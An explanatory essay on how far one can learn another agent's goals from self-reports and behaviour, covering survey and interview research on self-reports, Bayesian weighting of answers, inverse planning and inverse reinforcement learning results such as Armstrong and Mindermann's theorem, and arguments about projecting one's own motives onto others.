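# Inferring other agents' goals by asking them, and how reliable their answers are

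## What it takes to learn an agent's goals by asking

Goal inference means working out what another agent is trying to achieve. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a government or an AI system. Its goal is an outcome that its choices tend to bring about and that it would give something up to reach. People infer goals whenever they hire, negotiate or decide whom to trust. Asking is the obvious method because it takes little effort and can reveal reasons that nobody else would have guessed, but it is harder to know how far to believe the answer.

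Suppose a project at work has fallen behind, and a colleague from another team offers to give up her weekend to help. She may want the project to succeed, she may want the credit, or she may want both. Bowler and colleagues (2009), in the *Journal of Managerial Issues*, cite Bolino's earlier argument that many acts of good citizenship at work may be self-promotion. In the two field studies in *Good soldiers and good actors*, the wish to do good was more strongly associated with helping among employees who also wanted to look good.

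A teammate (the observer) has three ways to learn what she (the target) is after. He can ask her, watch what she does, or assume that she is much like him and consider what would have made him give up a weekend. If he watches her, he might see whether she still turns up once she knows her name will not be on the report. Most people mix the three methods. Malle (2005), in *Three Puzzles of Mindreading*, describes observers who combine what they see, what they know of the person, what she tells them and how far they trust her, often using their own mind as the default guide. He also argues that desires and intentions are harder to infer than emotions. Anyone who knows a person is at a funeral can make a fair guess at her feelings, but her desires may be peculiar to her.

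Watching the colleague isn't enough, because the same weekend's work serves both goals, and formal results show that behaviour alone cannot determine the goal behind it. Modelling her on oneself works only as far as she is similar. Asking has its own problems, but often there is no substitute. Small and Cook (2021) point out in *Using Interviews to Understand Why* that an onlooker cannot see a decision not to act, and that people under someone else's power often change their behaviour to hide what they want.

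### Four conditions for a true and useful answer

What a target says about her own goals, motives or likely conduct is a self-report. The observer can learn her goal from it if four things hold:

- She has a settled goal to report.
- She has access to it, meaning that she knows what it is.
- She is willing to say it.
- He understands her words as she meant them.

People often don't have the settled goal that asking requires. Small and Cook think that most actions probably involve no prior reflection on motives. They borrow an example from the sociologist Alfred Schutz, who walks through a garden deep in conversation and turns left or right without choosing to. If asked why he went left, he might well give a reason, because people tend to describe unplanned acts as deliberate. Small and Cook call this intentionality bias. One of their cases is a 21-year-old mother who told interviewers that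 she had not been planning a child but had done nothing to prevent one. "Did you want a baby?" has no correct yes-or-no answer for her. Some interviewers therefore ask how something came about instead of why, which lets people answer that it happened by accident.

Some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. The best-known evidence is a gambling study in a Las Vegas casino, which Slovic describes in *The Construction of Preference*. Players saw two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The players first chose the bet they preferred, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose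 the safer bet put a higher price on the risky one.

Slovic's explanation for why people choose one bet but put a higher price on another is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice gives more weight to the chances of winning. Economists tried to discredit the finding with real incentives and tighter controls, but kept reproducing it. It disappeared only in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex or perhaps unfamiliar, and it doesn't imply that people have no stable likes. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports 22 studies in which context affected stated prices less than it affected choices, at least for goods whose features track market prices.

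A constructed preference is real, and reporting it is honest, but the observer's question helped to form it, and a different question might have led to a different preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people build preferences out of reasons and values, and that an observer needs to learn these to predict how someone will judge new options. If this is right, the observer should ask the colleague what she cares about in her work before asking whether she would rather have success or credit.

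A target with a settled goal may still not know what it is. Schwitzgebel (2024) notes in *Introspection* that people can learn about their own minds as they learn about other people's, for example by noticing patterns in their past behaviour. People are generally thought to also have a way of knowing their own minds that no one else has, which philosophers call privileged access. A self-report is most useful where the target has this access. Where she lacks it, she may give a sincere but invented explanation, which psychologists call confabulation. Small and Cook describe people who ran out of a house after the first of a series of explosions. Some explained that they had run to escape before the house blew up, but when they ran, nobody could have known that more explosions would follow. They had explained their action by a thought they could only have had later, and the explanation made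 them look sensible.

Most people worry first about whether targets are willing to tell the truth. Targets lie or leave things out because the truth would embarrass them, because they fear disapproval, or because they have a material stake in what the observer believes. In a 1967 study that Small and Cook discuss, men told the researcher Liebow that others had pushed them into marriage. One said his grandmother had promised him 50 dollars to marry. Liebow observed the men for a long time and talked with their wives and girlfriends, and found that the stories were false. He concluded that the men were protecting themselves against embarrassment in case the marriage failed. These lies made the men look weaker, so an observer who discounts only flattering answers would have missed them.

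Even a frank and well-informed answer can mislead if the speaker and listener understand the question differently. Schober, Conrad and Fricker, in *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, gave people fictional circumstances and had professional interviewers question them by telephone, so the researchers knew the right answers. In plain cases the answers were almost perfect. In unclear cases, such as whether a floor lamp is furniture or whether babysitting for several families counts as one job, people were right only 27% of the time when nobody clarified the question. They did not always ask for clarification when they needed it.

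People also overestimate how many others share their meanings. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People asked the same question twice gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only half the time. People expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them across most of the range of actual agreement.

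People probably agree less about what words for motives mean than about what words for birds mean. Malle discusses a video in which a student who has failed to get into medical school complains that a successful friend is bragging. Viewers called the student envious, though he would presumably have called himself indignant. Malle thinks the two descriptions pick out different parts of one tangled state, so neither has to be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. When the colleague says that she wants to help, she may mean that she cares how the project turns out, or only that she is happy to help with it.

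An answer can pass on all four counts and still leave out a more important reason. Small and Cook describe an immigrant from El Salvador who stayed in San Francisco when her husband moved to Washington. Asked why, she said that it snows there, which was a real but smaller reason. When the interviewer pressed her at their next meeting, she added that she had found babysitting work and could support herself.

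### Goals, motives and predictions

"What do you want?" covers at least three questions. One is about the colleague's lasting goals, such as a wish for recognition that shapes her choices over years. Another is about her motive, the goal that led her to make this particular offer. A third is about how she expects to act, for instance whether she would do the same work anonymously.

A target may answer one of these well and another badly. The colleague may know exactly why she offered and still misjudge what she will do on Saturday morning, because that also depends on how tired she is and what else comes up. Someone else may predict his own behavior well from long experience ("I always end up saying yes") without knowing why he does it.

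People also answer a different question from the one asked, without noticing. In research that Small and Cook review, Brenner found that people answered "How often do you attend religious services?" less accurately than a question about the last time they went. They took the general question to be about how religious they were, and answered that. An observer who asks people to predict their behavior may similarly get a statement of their ideals.

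Lasting goals are also hard to learn by asking. Psychologists measure them directly with questionnaires and indirectly by scoring the stories people make up about pictures. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 49 papers covering 6,151 people and found a correlation of 0.13 between the two kinds of measure. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, a reanalysis of three studies with 309 people, found that people's stated personal goals correlated with their questionnaire answers but hardly at all with their indirect scores. The psychologists behind these measures conclude that people have two separate motivational systems and that questionnaires measure only one. If so, self-reports may be accurate about the goals people consciously hold but leave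 out a good part of what motivates them.

### How much an answer is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on what an observer should learn from an answer that may be false. It is simplest in odds:

*new odds = old odds × P(answer | sincere) ÷ P(answer | self-interested)*

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the answer would be from a sincere helper with how probable it would be from a self-interested one.

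Suppose an observer thinks a colleague is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested, and the colleague says "I want to help". Suppose also that a sincere helper would say this 95% of the time, and a self-interested one would say it 80% of the time because it is polite. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so the observer's belief that she is sincere rises from 50% to 54%. If self-interested helpers said it only 20% of the time, the ratio would be 4.75 and the belief would rise to 83%. Her statement is stronger evidence in the second case only because self-interested helpers are less likely to make it.

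An unexpected answer changes an observer's belief more than the expected one does. On the first set of figures, 5% of sincere helpers and 20% of self-interested ones would give an unexpected answer, perhaps that they could use the credit. An observer who hears such an answer should lower the probability that the helper is sincere from 50% to 20%.

Honesty alone does not raise the ratio. If people who are after credit sincerely believe that they are there to help, they will say so, and their answer will be no better evidence than a lie. Asking again adds little, because someone who has said it once will probably repeat it whatever her goal. Other kinds of evidence can add a lot. Suppose the colleague keeps working after she learns that the credit will go elsewhere, and that 90% of people who want to help would do so but only 30% of those who want credit. That triples the odds that she wants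 to help and, together with the weak answer, raises the probability to 78%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if, among people with the same goal, those who give the answer are no more likely than the rest to keep working.

All of this assumes the percentages are known. To measure how often self-interested helpers claim to be sincere, someone must first identify those helpers without relying on what they say about their goals.

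### Why answers are hard to check

No one can observe a goal directly, so checking a self-report requires other evidence and an assumption connecting that evidence to the goal. Small and Cook's rule is that outside evidence helps only if it bears on the same thing as the report. Suppose a woman says she meant to become pregnant, and her partner says it was an accident. He may be right, but he has no direct access to her intentions and may be describing his own ambivalence. Small and Cook suggest that her use of contraception at the time would be better evidence. It probably would, though inferring her intention from it still assumes that she used it to avoid pregnancy.

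Experimenters can do better by arranging for two goals to lead to different acts. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, wanted to know whether people who feel for a sufferer help for the sufferer's sake or their own. People might help, for example, to get rid of their own unpleasant feeling. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains the test, which is to make it easy for people to walk away from the sight of the suffering. Those who only want relief should then help less often, since leaving is an easier way to get it, while those who want the suffering to end should help as much as before. Batson and Shaw judged that the results up to then gave impressive support to altruism. But the test doesn't rule out every selfish goal. Someone who helps to avoid feeling guilty afterwards also helps when escape is easy, so this test alone can't distinguish her from an altruist.

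The most direct check compares what people say they want with what they choose. Across five experiments with 2,191 people, *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) found that people's reports of how much they wanted various outcomes tracked their choices closely, and better than observers' guesses did. This is good evidence that self-reports carry information about later or hidden choices, but it is evidence about motives only if we assume that the choices reveal what people wanted. That assumption can fail, as it may have with the casino players, who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Slovic does not treat their choice as the true preference and their price as the mistake.

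## What theory says about reading goals from behaviour

The casino players' behaviour alone could not show which bet they really preferred. An observer also has to assume something about how an agent's goals lead to its actions. Formal theories make that assumption explicit, so a reader can see how much of a conclusion rests on it and how much on the evidence.

### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and works back to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, argue that people do this when they watch one another, and express the idea with Bayes' rule:

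*P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for each goal the target might have, then scales the results so they add up to 1. The last term is how likely each goal seemed before the observer saw the actions. The term before it is how likely someone with that goal would be to take those actions. The observer needs a theory of how people act to estimate this.

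Baker and colleagues assume that a target usually takes the better action but sometimes doesn't. For a given goal, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where value is what the action is worth to someone with that goal, after subtracting its drawbacks. β measures how reliably the target chooses better actions. When β is 0, she acts at random, and when it is high, she almost always does what is best for her goal.

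Suppose a walker comes to a fork. Turning left is worth 2 to her if she wants to reach A and 0 if she wants to reach B, and turning right is worth the reverse. With β at 1, she turns left with probability e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) if she wants to reach A, which is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. If she wants to reach B, she turns left with probability 0.12. If both goals seemed equally likely at the start, an observer who sees her turn left should give A a probability of 0.88.

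Suppose instead that the observer assumes she prefers the worse action as strongly as the first walker preferred the better one (β = −1). The same left turn now gives A a probability of 0.12, so he draws the opposite conclusion.

Watching for longer won't necessarily correct him. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that the walker is sensible and a 10% chance that she is perverse. One left turn raises the probability that she wants A to 0.80. If she meets the same fork repeatedly and mostly turns left, that probability approaches 0.90, the chance he first gave to her being sensible. It goes no higher, because a perverse walker who wanted B would turn left just as often as a sensible one who wanted A.

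To find out whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They told the participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals, and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall with a gap stood between the dot and goal B. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought B less likely, because anyone heading for B would have taken the shortcut. The model also gave B a lower probability.

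The model's best version, in which the dot could change goals along the way, correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. A rule of thumb that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96, and did worse mainly where the latest move was ambiguous and the earlier path was not. In a second experiment, people judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point on its path. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal version, 0.57 for the fixed-goal version and 0.91 for the rule of thumb. In a third experiment, people predicted new routes from old ones. A version that allowed for stops on the way reached 0.96, and none of the others got above 0.54.

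These are good fits, but they measure agreement with human observers rather than accuracy, since the dots had no goals. The experiments are evidence that people treat others as roughly rational, but they don't test whether others are.

The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as carelessness, so it fitted people's ratings best with a low β. The more flexible model could explain the same detour as a change of goal. Goals are harder to infer from behaviour because an observer can often keep a theory about someone's goal by changing his theory of how well she pursues it.

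### Every goal fits every behaviour

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. A program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, which rates how good or bad each action is for that person in each situation. One hope is that machines could learn what people want this way, without anyone having to write it down. Most methods assume that people act optimally, or optimally with some random noise, like Baker and colleagues' walkers. But people make systematic mistakes, so a program would ideally infer a person's goals and mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both.

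Their set-up has three parts. A policy describes what the target does in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the target's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the target if the planner turns that reward function into her actual policy, π, which is written p(R) = π.

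Suppose an observer knows an agent's whole policy π, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. For any reward function R, there is still some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) that produces π from R. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. The actions of an agent with this planner reveal nothing about its goals, because it would act the same way whatever it wanted.

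That planner sounds like a cheat, and Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs of this kind degenerate. They describe three, which are easy to picture with the colleague who gave up her weekend:

- She wants nothing at all. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do precisely what she does, at each moment, for its own sake. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and her planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
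- She hates everything she does. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Nobody would believe any of these explanations of a colleague's behaviour, yet each correctly predicts what she does in every situation. An observer who only wants to know whether she will turn up on Saturday can use any of them, but one who wants to act on her behalf needs to know which is true. If she hates everything she does, for example, helping her would mean stopping her. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the target's behaviour would make the helper's loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

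They compare the result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. Behaviour is what someone does. Calling part of it a mistake means comparing it with what the person should have done, given their goals, which the behaviour alone doesn't show.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't rule out the degenerate pairs by preferring the simplest explanation. Scientists often use simplicity to choose between explanations that fit the same data. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists draw the smooth one.

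They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that contains a planner and reward function that fit the target can produce her policy with one extra step, by running the planner on the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few lines to build once the policy is available, so they are about as simple as any explanation that fits can be.

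A sensible explanation, one that matches our ordinary sense of when people are rational, probably needs more information. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It needs the same detail for every other bias, and it has to distinguish bias from taste in each case. All of this makes the explanation longer, so a preference for short explanations disfavours it.

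This last step is a conjecture, and the weakest part of the argument. The shortest description of human behaviour may well contain goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, because that is how brains work. But reversing both the goals and the way of pursuing them gives another description that fits the same behaviour. In the reversed description, the target wants the opposite of what she really wants and is bad at getting it in exactly the opposite way. The two descriptions are about the same length, since a program that finds the smallest number is no longer than one that finds the largest. A preference for simplicity therefore gives no good reason to think that people want what they seem to want instead of its exact opposite.

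Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some repairs. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute doesn't remove the degenerate ones. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would rule out the three degenerate pairs above, but someone could build others by using one pair in some situations and another in the rest. Because the length of a program depends on the programming language, someone could also rig a language to make the right answer the shortest, but they would have to know the right answer already.

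### What Alice wants

People who hate everything they do are hard to take seriously, so Armstrong offers a more ordinary case, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke, in *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*. Alice and Bob are the only players left in a hand of poker. In the version that Armstrong and Mindermann use, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, matching his bet and showing her cards, or fold and let him have the pot.

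She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and think that he'll be in a better mood later if he wins. What she does depends on her goal and on what she thinks he is holding:

| | She thinks her hand is better | She thinks Bob has the tens |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be after Bob and trust his confident manner. Calling makes sense in either case. An observer can rule out two of the four combinations of goal and belief, but he is no closer to knowing what she wants, because a different goal paired with a different belief can lead to the same action.

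Watching Alice play other hands may not help either. If she wants Bob, she might still have played hard earlier in the evening because she thought he would enjoy beating a good opponent. Armstrong accepts that giving Alice more options, such as raising the bet, might separate the four combinations. But a richer game also allows for more beliefs and motives, including mixed motives.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, in practice, an observer could learn a lot by watching Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. With her belief fixed, a call or a fold would show which outcome she wanted, but only if the observer assumes, as nearly everyone does, that she is trying to get what she wants.

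### Older ambiguities and small errors

Researchers have long known that behaviour doesn't fully reveal a target's goals, even to an observer who knows exactly how the target plans. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward or adding 5 to each changes neither the target's decisions nor its preferences.

Another kind of ambiguity is called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number. Then change the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by adding

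*γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the target puts on a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. If γ is 0.95, this could mean paying her 95 to enter a city and charging her 100 to leave it on the next step. A charge of 100 one step later feels like 95 now, so the two cancel out and she has no reason to change her route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that, with the planner, the discount factor and the workings of the environment all known, behaviour fixes the reward function up to a change of this kind and no further.

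An observer can often deal with these ambiguities by changing the environment and watching what the target does next. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a trivial reward function, which scores each action by the logarithm of how often the target takes it, fits any behaviour perfectly, but that experiments in altered environments can help to find the real one. If a driver always takes the coast road, a toll on it will show how much she likes the view. Such experiments cannot solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their observer already knows what the target would do in all of them.

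An observer can't learn the planner from behaviour, so he has to assume one, and his assumption will be at least slightly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a slightly wrong planner can lead to a very wrong goal. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank every possible policy in the same order and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. If the observer has the discount factor wrong by any amount, no standard method can guarantee an error below 0.5. The same holds if he is slightly wrong about how actions affect the environment.

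The city example shows why. Suppose two reward functions differ only by a shaping term, with Φ at 1,000 for the city and 0 everywhere else. An observer who believes γ is 0.95 regards them as interchangeable. But if the target's γ is really 0.94, the reward for arriving and the penalty for leaving no longer quite cancel, and one of the two functions gives her an extra 10 every time she arrives in the city. If her other rewards are around 1, that bonus will dominate her choices. With a larger Φ, an even smaller error in γ would have the same effect.

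Observers often misjudge β, the target's reliability, but they will still rank the policies correctly as long as the rest of their model is right. So it is fairly safe to misjudge how often people make random mistakes, but it is dangerous to misjudge the structure of their behaviour, such as how they weigh the future.

Skalse and Abate's worst-case results show that large errors are possible, but not that they are common. An observer who can rule out strange reward functions in advance, such as one with an enormous bonus for entering a particular city, might avoid many of these errors, but would then be relying on another assumption about what people want. The observer may also get no warning of a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that with the wrong model of behaviour the method still produces a well-defined reward function,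 which need not be the target's own.

### Whether asking gets round the problem

The theorem also applies to what the target says about her goal, because a complete account of her behaviour includes how she would answer anyone who asked. For any goal she might have, some planner would produce the answer "I want to help", so her answer can't reveal her goal either.

An observer who learns from her answer is therefore assuming something about how goals produce speech. The two percentages in the odds calculation for the colleague were such an assumption. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong treats even the rule "stated regret is accurate" as one. This rule can distinguish between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, but the behaviour can't confirm the rule.

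Asking can still resolve uncertainty that watching can't. Suppose the observer who is stuck at 90% for A asks the walker who keeps turning left where she is going, and she says "A". If he assumes that both sensible and perverse walkers answer truthfully 95% of the time, his confidence rises to more than 99%. The answer helps because he expects perverse walkers to walk the wrong way but not to lie about their goal. If he thinks they speak as perversely as they walk, he stays at 90%, because a perverse walker who wants to reach B would also say "A". How much he learns from asking depends on whether the things that distort her actions also distort her answers.

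Alice is a bad person to ask, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about attraction and poker. One reader of Armstrong's post wondered whether asking about her beliefs instead would help. In principle it would, because if Alice truthfully said that she thought Bob had the tens, her call would show that she wanted him to win. An observer who doubts what people say about their motives might do better to ask what they expected to happen, then infer their motives from that and their actions. This probably fails with Alice too, since good players don't like to reveal how they read a hand.

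Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, built a model that uses words and actions together. A human and a robot move around a grid of locked doors, keys and four coloured gems. The human wants one of the gems, and may begin by giving the robot an instruction. An onlooker has to work out which gem the pair are after. The rule extends Baker and colleagues' one:

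*P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | plan) × P(actions | plan)*

The plan is the best one for the goal. The model finds the steps in that plan that the robot has to carry out. It then uses GPT-3, an early large language model, to estimate how likely someone who wanted those steps done would be to use the human's words. The model also assumes that the human speaks 95% of the time when the robot has something useful to do and 5% of the time when it doesn't, so silence is evidence that the human can manage alone.

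In one scene the human can walk straight to the green gem, while the red, yellow and blue gems are behind a red door and a blue door. She says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" She wouldn't need help to reach the green gem, and if she wanted the red one she would have asked for the red door, which is nearer to it. So although she never said which gem she wanted, her request implies that it is the yellow or the blue one.

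Ying and colleagues showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. Before anyone had moved, people who saw the instructions gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, while the others gave it 0.23, about the same as guessing among four gems. Halfway through, the figures were 0.56 and 0.44, and by the end they were 0.94 and 0.92. The instructions therefore helped most at the start, and people then identified the goal mostly from the actions. The model's probabilities correlated with people's at 0.965 when both had the instructions, and at 0.87 when only the people did.

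Unlike the maze experiments, this one gives some evidence about accuracy, because the researchers set each team's goal in advance. But they also wrote the instructions. The human and the robot had the same goal, so she had no reason to mislead it, and she always knew what that goal was. The experiment shows how useful words are for inferring goals when the assumption about speech is true. Even then, Ying and colleagues noticed that the model could go wrong if the human stood still for a few extra steps. They also note that real speakers may leave out important steps or describe a plan that isn't the best one.

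### Assumptions that people share

People regularly work out what others want, and the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Yet they often agree about what a person wants and when she is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation, perhaps because human minds are built alike. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a goal and as roughly rational behaviour.

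Some assumptions about how goals relate to behaviour are so familiar that people rarely notice them. Defining a goal as an outcome that an agent's choices tend to bring about, for example, rules out an agent who hates everything she does. That definition alone also can't resolve harder cases, such as a man who has failed his driving test five times. His choices tend to bring about failure, but nobody thinks he wants to fail. Economists who read preferences directly from choices face the same difficulty, and Armstrong and Mindermann regard this method as an approximation that is often acceptable but that people can take too far.

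People can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that their shared assumptions are right. They also disagree about some things. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These disagreements support the claim that a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour contains a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour. They also mean that there is sometimes no single answer to what most people would say someone wants.

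Armstrong later looked for the shared assumptions in people's heads. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he suggests that people judge themselves and others using small pieces of mental models, such as "he's being silly" or "I'm irrational around them". These pieces are often similar from person to person. For example, most people agree that drink makes a person less rational. If researchers could identify which piece someone was using, they could infer her goals from it instead of from her behaviour.

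He lists three ways to get at these pieces. Researchers might look at the mental model directly. They might look for regret and surprise, which show that events differed from the model's predictions. Or they might decide that certain statements in certain circumstances are roughly true, which he calls privileged output. Self-reports belong in this third group. In his example, a relaxed, sober person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than a worker with an insecure job on stage in front of the whole office. He admits that people would use introspection and their own mental models to choose those circumstances, so the method relies on the shared assumptions it is meant to uncover.

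The theorem is about behaviour, so looking inside the target gets round it in a way that asking doesn't. Two minds can behave identically while working differently. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* applies this to the poker game, with Alice's mind running a short program that estimates her chance of winning and then decides whether to call. It seems fair to say that she is trying to win if the program calls when the estimate is above one half, and trying to lose if it calls when the estimate is below one half. Given suitable estimates, the two programs would make the same decision, but anyone who could read them would know which Alice was trying to win.

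The reader still has to know that the number in the program is Alice's estimate of her chance of winning. Suppose the number depends only on how confident Bob looks. It might be Alice's guess at how good his cards are, but if she thinks he is a bluffer, she might take a confident look as a sign that his cards are bad. A reader who interprets the number the wrong way round will mistake a wish to win for a wish to lose, which is the same ambiguity as before, now inside her head. Armstrong suggests checking how the number changes over time. If it moves in the right direction whenever Bob turns over his cards, and also responds to the strength of Alice's own hand, it is more reasonable to treat it as an estimate of who will win.

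## Arguments for and against assuming that others have similar motives

People's shared assumptions about one another may come largely from their own minds, the only ones they know from the inside. Someone who wonders why a colleague gave up her weekend can ask himself what would have made him do it. Psychologists call this projection, which means estimating another person's attitudes or motives from one's own. It works to the extent that the two people are alike, and the arguments for it differ on how alike they have to be and in what ways.

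### Using one's own mind as a guide

In *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument from analogy for believing that other people have feelings. In his own case he observed a sequence in which something affects his body, he has a feeling, and he behaves in a certain way. In other people he could observe only the first and last steps. Since their bodies resembled his, he concluded that they had feelings in between too. The teammate can argue the same way about motives. Whenever he has given up a weekend, he wanted the credit, so he can infer that she probably does too.

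The usual objection is that Mill generalises from a single case, which Wittgenstein thought irresponsible. One person's mind is weak evidence about everyone else's, and nobody can observe a second mind directly to check. But one case is sometimes enough. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one pure sample of copper doesn't need to test more, because she has good reason to think that all pure copper is alike. Mill's argument needs a similar reason to think that people are alike in the relevant way. Such a reason is easier to find for pain than for motives, since a hot stove hurts nearly everyone but people give up weekends for many different reasons.

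In the 1980s Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman proposed simulation theory, in which an observer imagines being in another person's situation with that person's beliefs and desires, decides what to do, and attributes the decision to that person. This doesn't require a premise that the two are similar. The rival view is that people apply a largely unspoken theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Goldman supported simulation with the example of two travellers who miss their flights, one by five minutes and the other by half an hour. Nearly everyone expects the first to be more upset, and they can reach that answer by imagining themselves in both positions, though few seem to have a rule about such cases.

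Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols replied that people often fail to predict reactions they would have themselves. For example, people who pick their own lottery ticket want several times as much money to sell it as people who were handed one, which surprises most people who hear about it. If people predicted others by simulating them with their own minds, they should predict this difference. Defenders of simulation can answer that people imagine the situation in too little detail, so the simulation starts from the wrong inputs.

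The dispute matters most for unfamiliar targets. Simulation works only if the target makes decisions in much the same way as the observer. A theory only has to be true of the target, so a biologist can predict that a moth will fly to a lamp even though she isn't drawn to it herself. Simulation also runs from goals to actions, so an observer who starts with an action has to try out goals until one produces it. He will probably try his own first, and he may stop there if it fits. For example, an observer who wants credit may assume that a colleague who worked over the weekend wanted it too.

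Donald Davidson based his principle of charity on the problem of interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker means and what she believes at the same time. If she says the same words whenever it rains, he can take them to mean "it's raining" only if he assumes that she has noticed the rain. Davidson concluded that interpretation cannot begin unless the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and reasonably consistent, by the interpreter's own standards.

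This argument shows only that the interpreter can't do without the assumption, not that it is true of any particular target. The assumption is also a weak guide to motives, because two people can share most of their beliefs about their surroundings and some standards of reasoning, as charity requires, and still want opposite things. Davidson later extended charity to values, and Richard Grandy suggested assuming instead that a target's beliefs and desires are related to each other as the interpreter's own would be in her place. Both versions again raise the question of how alike people's motives are.

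### How alike people are

The best-known reason to expect similar motives comes from evolutionary biology. Tooby and Cosmides argue in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) that complex mental abilities, like complex organs, depend on many genes working together. Because sexual reproduction shuffles genes each generation, hardly any child would inherit a complete working set if people differed in the genes for the basic design.

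Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) argues that practically everyone in a species shares its complex abilities. If an ability needs six genes, and one person in ten has each of them, the chance of having all six is one in a million. The genes would almost never do any good, so natural selection would not spread them. Complex abilities must therefore evolve one gene at a time. A gene that is useful only alongside another gives little advantage until nearly everyone has the other one, so by the time an ability depends on dozens of genes, practically the whole species has it.

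People still differ genetically in thousands of ways. Tooby and Cosmides think much of this variety exists because it protects against parasites. They compare it to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. The people inside would notice little difference, but termites that had eaten the wooden house could not move on to the brick one. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expect inherited psychological differences to be mostly differences of degree, like the differences in size and shape between stomachs, which all have the same basic design.

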